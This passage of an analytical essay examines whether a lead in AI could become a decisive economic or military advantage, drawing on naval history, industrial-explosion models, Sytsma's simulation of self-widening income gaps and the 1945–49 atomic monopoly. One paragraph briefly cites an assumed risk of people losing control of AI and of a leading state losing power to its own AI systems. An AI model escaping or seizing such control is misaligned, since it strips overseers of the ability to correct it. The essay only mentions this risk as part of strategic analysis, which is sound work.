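where f is how many times more firepower the new ship has and t is how many times more damage it can take. The number is squared because a larger fleet both fires more shells and spreads the enemy's shells over more ships. A ship with twice the firepower and twice the toughness of an older one could therefore fight two of them on equal terms. To fight 40, it would need f × t to reach 1,600. *Dreadnought* was nowhere near that compared with the battleships of 1905.

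HMS Dreadnought would have done much better against the ships of 1876, which is the 30-year gap Kokotajlo had in mind. She was faster and could hit them from well beyond the range of their guns, so most of them could not have fired back effectively and Lanchester's rule would no longer apply. Her main limit would have been ammunition, since she carried about 800 heavy shells. At Jutland in 1916, roughly 3 percent of heavy shells hit, which would give her 24 hits. Against slow ships that couldn't fire back, she could have moved closer and perhaps hit with 10 percent, or 80 shells. Those hits might have sunk several ships before she had to go home for more shells, while the rest could have sheltered in harbour behind mines and forts.

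Kokotajlo's claim is therefore plausible for one battle across a gap of 30 years, but Britain's actual lead over Germany was less than three years. He would reply that if progress became ten times as fast, a 34-month lead would equal about 28 years of progress at the original pace. But that is progress in design, and Britain would also have had to build ships ten times as fast to turn its lead into a fleet before Germany copied the design.

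### Why inventors often gain less than others

Britain had the first modern aircraft carrier in service by 1918, but the Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it saw carriers mainly as a source of aircraft to spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields that could attack on their own, which changed naval warfare.

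Horowitz explains such cases with his adoption capacity theory, which holds that how quickly a new way of fighting spreads depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. High costs favour rich countries, while having to reorganise deeply hurts established forces, especially when it threatens the careers of the people who run them. The Soviet Union could afford aircraft carriers but failed to master carrier warfare despite decades of trying.

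Dreadnoughts were expensive but fitted into the existing line of battle under the same admirals, so the richest incumbent stayed ahead. Carriers were both expensive and disruptive, which gave other rich navies an opportunity. A cheap but disruptive method might favour much weaker actors. Horowitz's example in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) is suicide bombing, which cost very little but was not adopted by established groups such as ETA and the Provisional IRA.

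AI could favor either incumbents or newcomers. Software that sorts drone footage doesn't threaten fighter pilots' status, so Horowitz expects air forces to accept it readily. Swarms of cheap drones would threaten both the pilots' status and the expensive aircraft they fly. He thinks first movers will gain little if military AI stays close to commercial products, which spread fast, and more if it requires secret research or computing that only a few can afford. Frontier training has become far more expensive since he wrote, which makes a larger first-mover advantage more likely.

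In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or machine tools, through many industries does more to help a country rise than inventing it first or dominating one new industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals because it had far more ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to work. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding attributes this largely to the wider spread of computing through the American economy.

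Ding and Allan Dafoe apply a similar argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). Electricity affected almost everything an army or navy did, from communications to aiming guns, but this took decades and depended on a strong civilian electrical industry. They expect AI to have similarly broad and gradual effects. On this view, a country that trains the best model but uses it in few factories, offices and barracks could lose to one that uses a slightly worse model widely.

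The evidence for both theories comes from periods when people had to learn each new technology. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks human-level AI will spread differently. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) compares it to the arrival of many skilled workers, who need much less training than people need to use a new machine. The shortage of engineers that Ding describes would disappear if AI could do the engineers' work. The reluctant admirals that Horowitz describes would remain an obstacle unless AI systems replaced them too.

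An article in Foreign Affairs argues that private companies and academics will make most AI-driven discoveries, and that these will reach America's rivals quickly, so Washington will have little time to turn each one into a lasting advantage. To do this, the government would need what the article calls a "conversion machine", meaning the ability to predict and assess breakthroughs and then develop and deploy new security capabilities before rivals do.

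This is good advice for cybersecurity, where a few weeks are enough to repair many flaws. It is harder to follow when the advantage requires a factory. If a discovery leaks after six months and the leader needs three years to build a plant that uses it, a rival that can build one in two years will finish first.

### An industrial explosion

So far, the time needed to build things has protected incumbents, but it would protect them much less if machines could build more machines without human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that after AI systems can do all mental work, physical production might grow faster and faster. At first, AI systems would direct human workers. Robots would then build and run factories that make more robots. In the last stage, machines would assemble products atom by atom.

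Today, a country that doubled its number of factories would not have enough people to run them. Robots would remove this limit because factories could build them. Davidson estimates that physical capital, meaning machines, buildings and infrastructure, would double in about a year soon after AI reached human level. He thinks that much later, with the best possible technology, it might double in weeks.

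Some readers of *The Industrial Explosion* thought its estimates were too cautious. One objected that the estimate for AI-directed labour assumes the best workers are only moderately better than average, so it would be too low if a few are many times better. Another questioned why the article treats the speed at which living things reproduce as an upper limit for machines, since a good designer might do better than evolution.

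Binder reaches the same one-year figure by a different route. The US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from every other industry. He adds the cost of replacing workers with robots and computers, keeps everything else at 2017 methods, and calculates how fast this economy could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything. The doubling time is

0.69 / g,

where g is the value of new capital that each dollar of existing capital produces in a year, after replacing what wears out. With today's working hours g is about 0.56, so production doubles in 15 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* raises g to 0.79 by running factories around the clock, which cuts the doubling time to under 11 months. If people consumed half of what the economy produced, it would take about twice as long.

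Binder assumes no new science, but he also makes the very ambitious assumption that machines can already do every job in the supply chain. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

Getting started would also be slow, because the present economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* measures the size of the economy by energy output, since every industry needs energy. In Binder's model, with today's working hours, energy output first doubles in 4.3 years, then in 1.9, then in 1.5. Round-the-clock work shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays lengthen it to about four. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

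Slow early growth makes a head start less useful for seizing power. Binder writes that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, which is true once growth has reached full speed. In his model with today's working hours, though, the leader takes 4.3 years to double its energy output. If a rival starts two years later and follows the same path, the leader is less than 2 to 1 ahead at that point. After 7.7 years, the leader has eight times its original output but is still less than 4 to 1 ahead, and the rival has had most of a decade to notice.

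Chip production could slow industrial growth further. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader suggested that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the hardest part. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but he had not studied them in detail. The reader's worry seems reasonable because chip plants take at least 2.5 years to build. More money can pay for more plants at once, but it does much less to shorten the time each one takes to build.

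Another objection is that physical work may be far harder to automate than mental work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* gives an example in which computing grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines take over a mental task that needs ten times today's computing after 11.5 years, and a physical task that needs 100 million times today's computing after 92 years. These requirements are invented for illustration, so the 92 years is not a forecast. If computing tripled every year instead, the same physical task would take about 17 years. The example shows how a company could have superb AI engineers long before it had robots that could replace a plumber.

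Partial automation might also not lead to explosive growth. *When will androids outnumber humans? (2026)* distinguishes robots that only help people make more robots from robots that can sustain their own numbers. Suppose 100 robots help to make 80 new ones before they wear out, those 80 help to make 64, and so on. In total, 500 robots would eventually be built, including the first 100, and then none would be left unless human-run factories kept adding more. If each generation more than replaced itself, the population would grow, but it could still level off if something else ran short.

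Binder accepts that some jobs may stay human for a while. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, everyone released from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that people can learn the remaining jobs and want to do them. Workers would also keep a good deal of power over the economy, at least until machines could do those jobs too.

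### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

If growth did take off, a country might become dominant without fighting anyone. Tom Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the larger one pulls away. Davidson uses the formula

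Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose one country starts with 60 units of output and the other with 40, and k is 0.0005. The first then grows at 3 percent a year to begin with and the second at 2 percent.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
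| 20 | 150 | 67 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 6 |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 51 |

A few months later the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so the formula must stop holding before then. But even a short period of growth at these speeds would be enough to make the smaller country almost irrelevant.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if all the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or group of allies would therefore need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent.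 The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country can make everything it needs. To make the most advanced chips alone, the United States would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. Davidson suggests that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A government might accept that loss if its economy would soon be doubling every year, or it might reduce trade gradually.

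Davidson considers the spread of technology a much more serious obstacle. AI systems can supply engineering advice, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell advice to foreign manufacturers. If a German manufacturer bought it, the first generation of robot factories would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. Rivals could also buy a robot and take it apart. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by American companies. Davidson thinks allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries might block them, as might a small group that had seized power in a coup.

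A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version thought leaks would stop once AI systems replaced a laboratory's human staff, so even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, might outgrow the rest of the world. But a buyer could still take apart a robot to learn how it works, even if the laboratory kept its research secret. The commenter also assumes that nobody attacks the small country or imposes a very strong embargo, which a country with few raw materials could hardly survive.

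The leader in AI might not lead in factories. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the industrial race that follows. China already builds factories in less than half the time most Western countries need. If it obtained comparable AI a year after the original leader, that speed could be enough for it to overtake the leader in robots and weapons.

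A company would find it even harder. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and tries to overtake the rest of the world, which owns about $400 trillion. If its capital doubles every month, it will have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubles every year, as he and Binder estimate for the early stages, the company will need almost nine years, even if nobody else's capital grows. Davidson first thought monthly doubling was unlikely, but later found it more plausible because the company might already have AI far beyond human level. The company would also have to keep its monopoly and avoid government intervention while building factories across the landscape.

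## When an economic lead widens by itself

A country that is ahead in AI can earn more from it than its rivals do and spend the extra income on chips and data centres that extend its lead. Meanwhile, its rivals copy its technology and build their own data centres. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, models a contest between two economies to find when reinvestment widens the lead faster than copying narrows it.

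If an economic lead widens by itself, the leader has a decisive economic advantage, and no policy open to the follower can close the income gap in time to matter. This advantage depends more on whether the gap is growing than on its size. A country with three times its rival's income lacks it if the rival is catching up, while a country with 10 percent more income might have it. It also differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because a country could have the economic advantage without being able, or wanting, to rule anyone by force.

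### Three gaps that feed one another

Sytsma's two economies, or blocs, differ in how good their AI technology is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. He measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. A gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.69 means the leader is ahead by a factor of two, and 4.6 means a factor of 100. If Δx is the technology gap, Δz the deployment gap, Δh the hardware gap and Δy the income gap, then each year:

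change in Δx = φ + λx Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

change in Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary outside advantages in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How fast a technology gap shrinks (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
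| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How strongly extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The technology gap grows when the leader uses AI more widely than the follower and learns from that use. The leader can learn only from systems it runs, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. Better technology encourages wider use, but a hardware shortage pushes deployment back towards what the machines can support. The hardware gap grows when the leader earns more and invests the extra income.

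Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and tools. If investors respond at once to higher productivity, the income gap is Δx + Δz, or Δx + Δh when hardware is scarce. If they respond slowly, only 70 percent of that gap appears at first. A combined technology and deployment gap of 1 would then make the leader about twice as rich initially and 2.7 times as rich once investment caught up.

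### Divergence without an intelligence explosion

If λx is positive, a technology gap drives its own growth, as it would in an intelligence explosion, and the lead always widens in this model. The results are more surprising when λx is negative, so that the follower gradually copies the leader's technology.

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the technology gap is 1. Deployment then settles at a gap of ρ / |λz|, where better technology widens it as fast as the follower closes it. Learning from that deployment adds βρ / |λz| to the technology gap each year, and copying removes |λx|. Learning wins if

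βρ > λxλz.

When hardware is scarce, the leader has to turn its technology into income and its income into machines before it can learn more. The same reasoning then gives

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

Sytsma illustrates the model with a few invented settings. In the "scaling wall," AI progress stalls, leads decay quickly and the leader learns very little from deployment. In the "development flywheel," leads also decay quickly, but the leader learns a great deal from deployment. In the "stable gap," almost all values are moderate.

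| Settings | βρ against λxλz | If hardware is plentiful | βμ against λx(λh + μ) | If hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | Lead fades | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Lead fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | Lead grows | 0.09 against 0.02 | Lead grows |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | Lead grows | 0.01 against 0.015 | Lead stays bounded |

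The stable gap is stable only because a hardware shortage keeps the leader from pulling further ahead of the follower. With enough machines, the logarithmic gap would eventually double about every five years. Under the shortage, it takes about 32 years to halve, so over a 20-year simulation it looks like a permanent but limited lead.

Scarce hardware also slows the development flywheel, so the logarithmic gap doubles about every four and a half years instead of about once a year. Doubling a logarithm means squaring the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold. No real economy could follow such a path for long. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap in the model could settle at a very large but finite size.

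### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it had the outside advantages φ, ξ and ψ. The largest advantage, held for 24 months, would make the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's. After the head start, the advantage faded, and what happened next depended on the feedback.

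| Head start | Lead fades, fast investment | Lead fades, slow investment | 100-fold income gap by year 20, fast investment | 100-fold income gap by year 20, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

About a fifth of the runs converged regardless of how long the head start was. This is more a consequence of the mathematics than a discovery about economies, because neither condition for divergence depends on the size of the initial lead. A longer head start only helps a lead become large within 20 years if that lead was going to grow anyway.

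Sytsma chose a 100-fold gap to mark extreme cases, and he says a threshold of 80 or 120 would support the same conclusions. Two equal blocs would reach that gap in 20 years if the leader grew by 26 percent a year and the follower did not grow. If the leader then spent 10 percent of its income on hardware, one year of that spending would equal ten years of the follower's total output.

In the runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. Sytsma still counts these as decisive economic advantages because the gap was growing. That stretches his definition, since a follower that close behind might still have many ways to respond.

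Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 reached it mainly by reinvesting income in scarce hardware, and only two reached it through the development flywheel alone. Leaders that rely on the flywheel usually run short of machines as they expand, and their progress then depends on how fast they can buy more.

Runs with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap. In his summary, Sytsma gives a median of 14.5 years for the other runs and about three years for the fastest run overall.

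### Responding once the leader is five times richer

Sytsma also asks whether a follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap once the leader is five times as rich. He tests two policies. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, so that it learns less from deployment and has more trouble turning income into hardware. Ecosystem containment keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

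| Policy begun at a fivefold gap | 100-fold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gap avoided, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial failed against self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the 100-fold gap by little more than a year. The model's assumptions make the large contrast between the columns almost inevitable. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the average positive value drawn is 0.25, so most of the self-reinforcement remains. A policy that stopped the leader's AI systems from doing research, through sabotage or an agreement, might work much better, but Sytsma doesn't test one.

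The figures for the other runs come from only about 80 cases. They also show that a strong response reversed or contained almost all of these advantages after the follower had fallen far behind, so many of them were not decisive in the ordinary sense.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs where technology reinforces itself give this some support, since strong denial works about 25 percent of the time if it starts early enough, compared with 12 percent if it starts at a fivefold gap. But in the other runs, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and its strength makes a large difference.

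A follower would probably also struggle to carry out either policy. The United States restricts chip sales to China today, but it does so as the leader. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would have to restrict sales to an economy that probably buys most of the world's advanced chips.

### How much the chosen ranges matter

Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws assume that technology reinforces itself. The evidence on whether AI research will work that way is mixed, and nobody has shown that the probability is 62.5 percent. The results therefore don't establish a 50 percent chance that somebody will become 100 times as rich as everyone else.

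A reader can substitute other odds. Roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and about 78 percent of those reached a 100-fold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, about 5 percent did. If self-reinforcing technology has a chance p, the overall share is therefore about

0.78p + 0.05(1 − p).

The formula gives just over 50 percent with Sytsma's 62.5 percent chance, and about 20 percent if that chance is one in five instead. The lower result still uses all his other ranges, which are also open to question.

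The ranges for learning from deployment (β) and for the effect of technology on deployment both run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for either. Their average product is 0.25. The fastest copying and catch-up in his ranges multiply to only 0.108, so when hardware is plentiful, most draws favour the leader from the start. Even a β of 0.5 is very high, because a leader using AI 2.7 times as widely as its rival would then improve its relative technology by 65 percent a year from that experience alone. OpenAI had far more chatbot users than Google in 2023, but Google overtook it on Epoch AI's index two years later. A contest between two companies is weak evidence about whole economies, but it doesn't suggest that learning from users is nearly so powerful.

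The upper limit for λx, about 0.5 a year, comes from Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research. Sytsma supposes that automation would make software progress four times as fast, that half of the extra progress would matter for the wider economy, and that a quarter of that half would remain as a gap after others had copied the rest. The two fractions are guesses. The calculation also has the gap growing by a fixed amount each year, but in the model λx multiplies the gap, so the gap grows faster as it widens. The two growth rates match only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the leader speeds up more in the model than the estimate justifies.

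The lower limit comes from quite different evidence about how fast ordinary industrial knowledge becomes obsolete. At −0.30, copying alone takes 2.3 years to halve a technology gap. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes much faster copying in a model of two rival AI programmes. The follower closes about 11 percent of the gap each month by copying, which would halve it in about six and a half months if neither side did anything else. Gan chose this rate so that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Copying provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but contributes less as the gap shrinks.

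If technology spread through Sytsma's economies at Gan's rate, the lead would shrink when hardware was scarce, even with the development flywheel, because the two sides of the condition would be 0.09 and 0.13. The lead would still grow when hardware was plentiful. Gan's rate is an assumption about AI systems, and factories and hospitals probably take longer to adopt a technology than a laboratory takes to copy one. But Sytsma uses AI software to set the most favourable value for the leader and ordinary industry to set the least favourable one, which skews the range towards divergence.

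The range for reinvestment, which corresponds to spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of national output on AI infrastructure, is easier to defend. According to CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download*, the five largest American cloud companies plan to spend $600–700 billion on capital projects in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of American output. Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9 billion into Chinese AI. CIGI also notes that the main Chinese models are open-weight, so users can adapt them to local languages and run them without a giant data centre. The United States therefore has a large advantage in reinvestment, but open models are making it easier for others to catch up in technology.

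### If people still have to do some of the work

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour in every job. Each AI worker can be 1 to 16 times as productive as a person, where the upper figure comes from working about four times as many hours and being up to four times as efficient. The supply of machines, rather than workers, then limits production.

He also models the case where AI and people are imperfect substitutes. Extra AI adds less while people still do much of the work, so a lead in deployment takes longer to become a lead in income. Once AI does nearly everything, the result approaches that of his original model. He concludes that imperfect substitution changes the timing but does not rule out a decisive economic advantage.

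The timing may matter a great deal, though. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that an economy, like a chain, is limited by its weakest links. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates greatly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks. Binder calculates that machines would have to do 99% of tasks before the economy could expand 100-fold without running short of labour.

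*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this idea to American economic history. It finds that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, and that automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). A leader that grew at 13 percent for 20 years while its rival stood still would end up about 12 times as rich, far short of a 100-fold gap. Bayesian Investor thinks the scenario is too cautious and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. At that rate a 100-fold gap would be possible, but only if the follower somehow missed out on most of the growth.

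Jones adds that weak links may speed up the dangers of AI even as they slow its benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one. A newcomer might therefore be able to cripple a country's financial system long before it could outproduce that country.

### Allies, armies and loss of control

In a model with only two blocs, no country can change sides or trade with both, though much of the world would want to. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* includes "connector" economies, which pass investment between rival blocs.

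In this 2026 model, countries also trade the specialised capital that AI needs. A follower could use intermediaries to buy some of what the leader refused to sell it, although the leader could use them too.

Alliances also determine how big each bloc is. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the West can keep its edge over China only if allied countries pool their demand and production. A leader that used its advantage against its own allies might lose the scale it depended on. Forethought raises a related worry about any bloc that tries to outgrow everyone else. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might refuse to form the bloc unless a shared ideology or a binding promise holds them together.

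Sytsma says that the model traces income, not military power. The American economy is already hundreds of times as large as North Korea's, but North Korea has nuclear weapons and a powerful neighbour that doesn't want its government to fall. A follower that expected to become irrelevant might also use force while it still had a chance of winning. The leader might use a much smaller economic lead to build weapons and prevail over the follower years before becoming 100 times as rich.

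The model also assumes that AI systems do what their owners want. In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which includes people losing control of the AI. Gan assumes this figure, which is at the upper end of a range, and also considers 25 percent. Even a 25 percent risk would change the contest, because the leader might slow down to protect itself or lose power to its own AI systems.

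### A newcomer with better technology

Sytsma's simulations never start the leader behind in anything, so they don't test whether a newcomer with better technology could overtake an incumbent with more machines. But his equations can be used to work this out.

Suppose that, under the development flywheel settings with scarce hardware and fast investment, a newcomer has technology twice as good as the incumbent's but a quarter less hardware. The incumbent runs more AI, learns more from it and copies the newcomer's methods. The newcomer loses its technology lead after about three years and never catches up in hardware. It then falls further behind in technology, and about a year later its hardware deficit starts to widen too.

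With Sytsma's intelligence-explosion settings, the same newcomer wins, and would win even with 40 percent of the incumbent's hardware, because its better technology keeps improving itself while it slowly acquires machines. These results come from two sets of invented numbers, but the reason they differ is general. If technology spreads and learning requires machines, the feedback favours whoever already has the machines. A newcomer needs technology that improves itself, or some way to get hardware quickly.

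### How sudden a ten-year path would be

A gap that takes ten years to reach 100-fold lasts much longer than the weeks or months for which AI models have recently held the lead, and a government would see it in its trade figures and tax receipts. But a gap that widens by itself stays modest for most of that time. Suppose the leader starts out about 1.5 times as rich as the follower, and the logarithm of the ratio doubles every 2.8 years.

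| Year | Leader's income relative to follower's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 2.8 times |
| 6 | 5.4 times |
| 8 | 16 times |
| 10 | 100 times |

A follower that waits for a fivefold gap acts shortly before the end of the sixth year and has about four years left. It might be able to build one new chip plant in that time, but the leader would be building many more. The quickest path in the simulations took about three years in all, so a plant begun on the first day might not be finished in time.

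## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For just over four years, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It tested the first in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. The Soviet Union first tested one on 29 August 1949. This is the closest historical case to a sudden lead in a weapon that looked decisive. Yet during those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

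The United States was already an incumbent when it built the atomic bomb in 1945, because it had the world's largest economy. A newcomer with the same weapon would presumably have achieved less.

### What spies could supply

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the Americans had tested one. The US government published a general account of the project that August. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown that an atomic bomb would work, which had been the largest uncertainty. The first Soviet bomb roughly followed the American design.

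Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, writes that intelligence on the American programme saved the Soviet Union a year or two. If so, the monopoly would have lasted five or six years without the spies.

Spies could not supply uranium, though. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, explains that the United States had a near-monopoly of ore containing at least 50 percent uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with as little as 1 or 2 percent, which meant processing 50 to 100 tonnes of ore for each tonne of uranium. Britain and the United States also took control of supplies in other countries and restricted exports of equipment. The Soviet Union overcame these obstacles with ore from Czechoslovakia and the Urals, German specialists in refining it, and a factory in occupied Germany that made the pure calcium needed to extract the metal.

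To turn uranium into plutonium, the Soviet Union also needed a reactor and, as Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* points out, large quantities of either heavy water or pure graphite. Soviet engineers chose graphite. Their first production reactor started up in June 1948, almost three years after Hiroshima. At its initial power of 100 megawatts, such a reactor makes roughly 90 grams of plutonium a day, so the 6 kilograms for one bomb would take

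6,000 / 90 ≈ 67 days.

In practice, breakdowns interrupted the reactor's operation, and a separate plant had to extract the plutonium chemically. The test came 14 months after the reactor started.

Plants for enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb, took even longer. Fuchs had worked on the theory of one American enrichment method and told the Soviets what he knew, but their plant had problems, and no Soviet test used enriched uranium until October 1951.

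The Soviet Union took years to build an arsenal after its first successful test. According to Burr, it had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The United States had 438 bombs in 1951 and 841 in 1952, so its numerical lead grew rapidly after its monopoly ended. The Soviet stockpile did not overtake the American one until the late 1970s, more than 30 years after Fuchs described the bomb.

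### How few bombs there were

The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives the official count of American bombs. A table by Gartner in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* appears to show many more.

| Year | Official stockpile | Combined yield in megatons | Gartner's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
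| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The two columns probably contain the same information. Each of Gartner's figures is halfway between the official figures for that year and the next, rounded up when needed. The 1948 figure, for example, is (50 + 170) / 2 = 110. The later counts in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) are for the end of each fiscal year, which fell in June in the 1940s. Somebody seems to have estimated the December totals by averaging.

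Even the lower figures overstate what the United States could have dropped at short notice, because it stored the bombs as parts. In the spring of 1947 it probably had enough parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. About 39 people needed two days to put one together. The device that started the chain reaction contained polonium, which loses half its radioactivity every 138 days, so the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, had to keep making more.

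Hanford also made the plutonium, and American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recounts that technical problems threatened to close the plant at least partially in 1946. President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile only in 1947, and someone in the room remembered that he "looked grim and gray". The armed forces had no teams to assemble the few bombs they could have made.

Matters had improved by January 1949, when the air force had six assembly teams and more than 120 aircraft able to carry atomic bombs, according to Weapons and Warfare. It was less clear whether the crews could have found their targets. General Curtis LeMay, who took over the Strategic Air Command in late 1948, sent every aircraft that could fly on a mock attack against Dayton, Ohio, at the altitudes they would use in war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SAC's Half Century* quotes him as saying that "not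 one airplane, not one crew, completed the mission as briefed". LeMay had reason to make the test hard, because he wanted to shock officers who thought they were doing well, but a real attack would also have faced Soviet fighters and guns.

### What planners expected bombing to achieve

The first American plans for a war with the Soviet Union were vague about what to bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes Pincher, an early plan that proposed an atomic offensive against Soviet war industry but contained no detailed analysis of targets, because the planners lacked the intelligence to write one. In 1947, the military thought it would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, but it had 13.

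A later plan, Trojan, called for dropping 147 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, according to Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*. It was a plan for a war in the fiscal year that began in July 1948, when the official stockpile was about 50 bombs.

In May 1949, a committee of six officers, two from each service, reported on what Trojan's opening attacks would accomplish if every bomb reached its target. The committee's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) predicted that the attacks would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure up to 4 million more and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee thought the Soviet Union could repair the damage unless further attacks followed.

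The officers did not expect the bombing alone to make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its control over the population, and they thought most Soviet people would probably become more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into western Europe and the Middle East, though fuel shortages would slow them later. These conclusions are easy to believe, because the Soviet Union had recently won a war in which it lost some 27 million people.

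They were partly guesswork, and a draft memorandum to the Secretary of Defense described the psychological conclusions as informed opinions on a controversial matter. The services were also competing for money, and the navy had an interest in doubting what air force bombers could do. The officers still considered the bomb the only means of rapidly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and thought the advantages of using it early would be "transcending".

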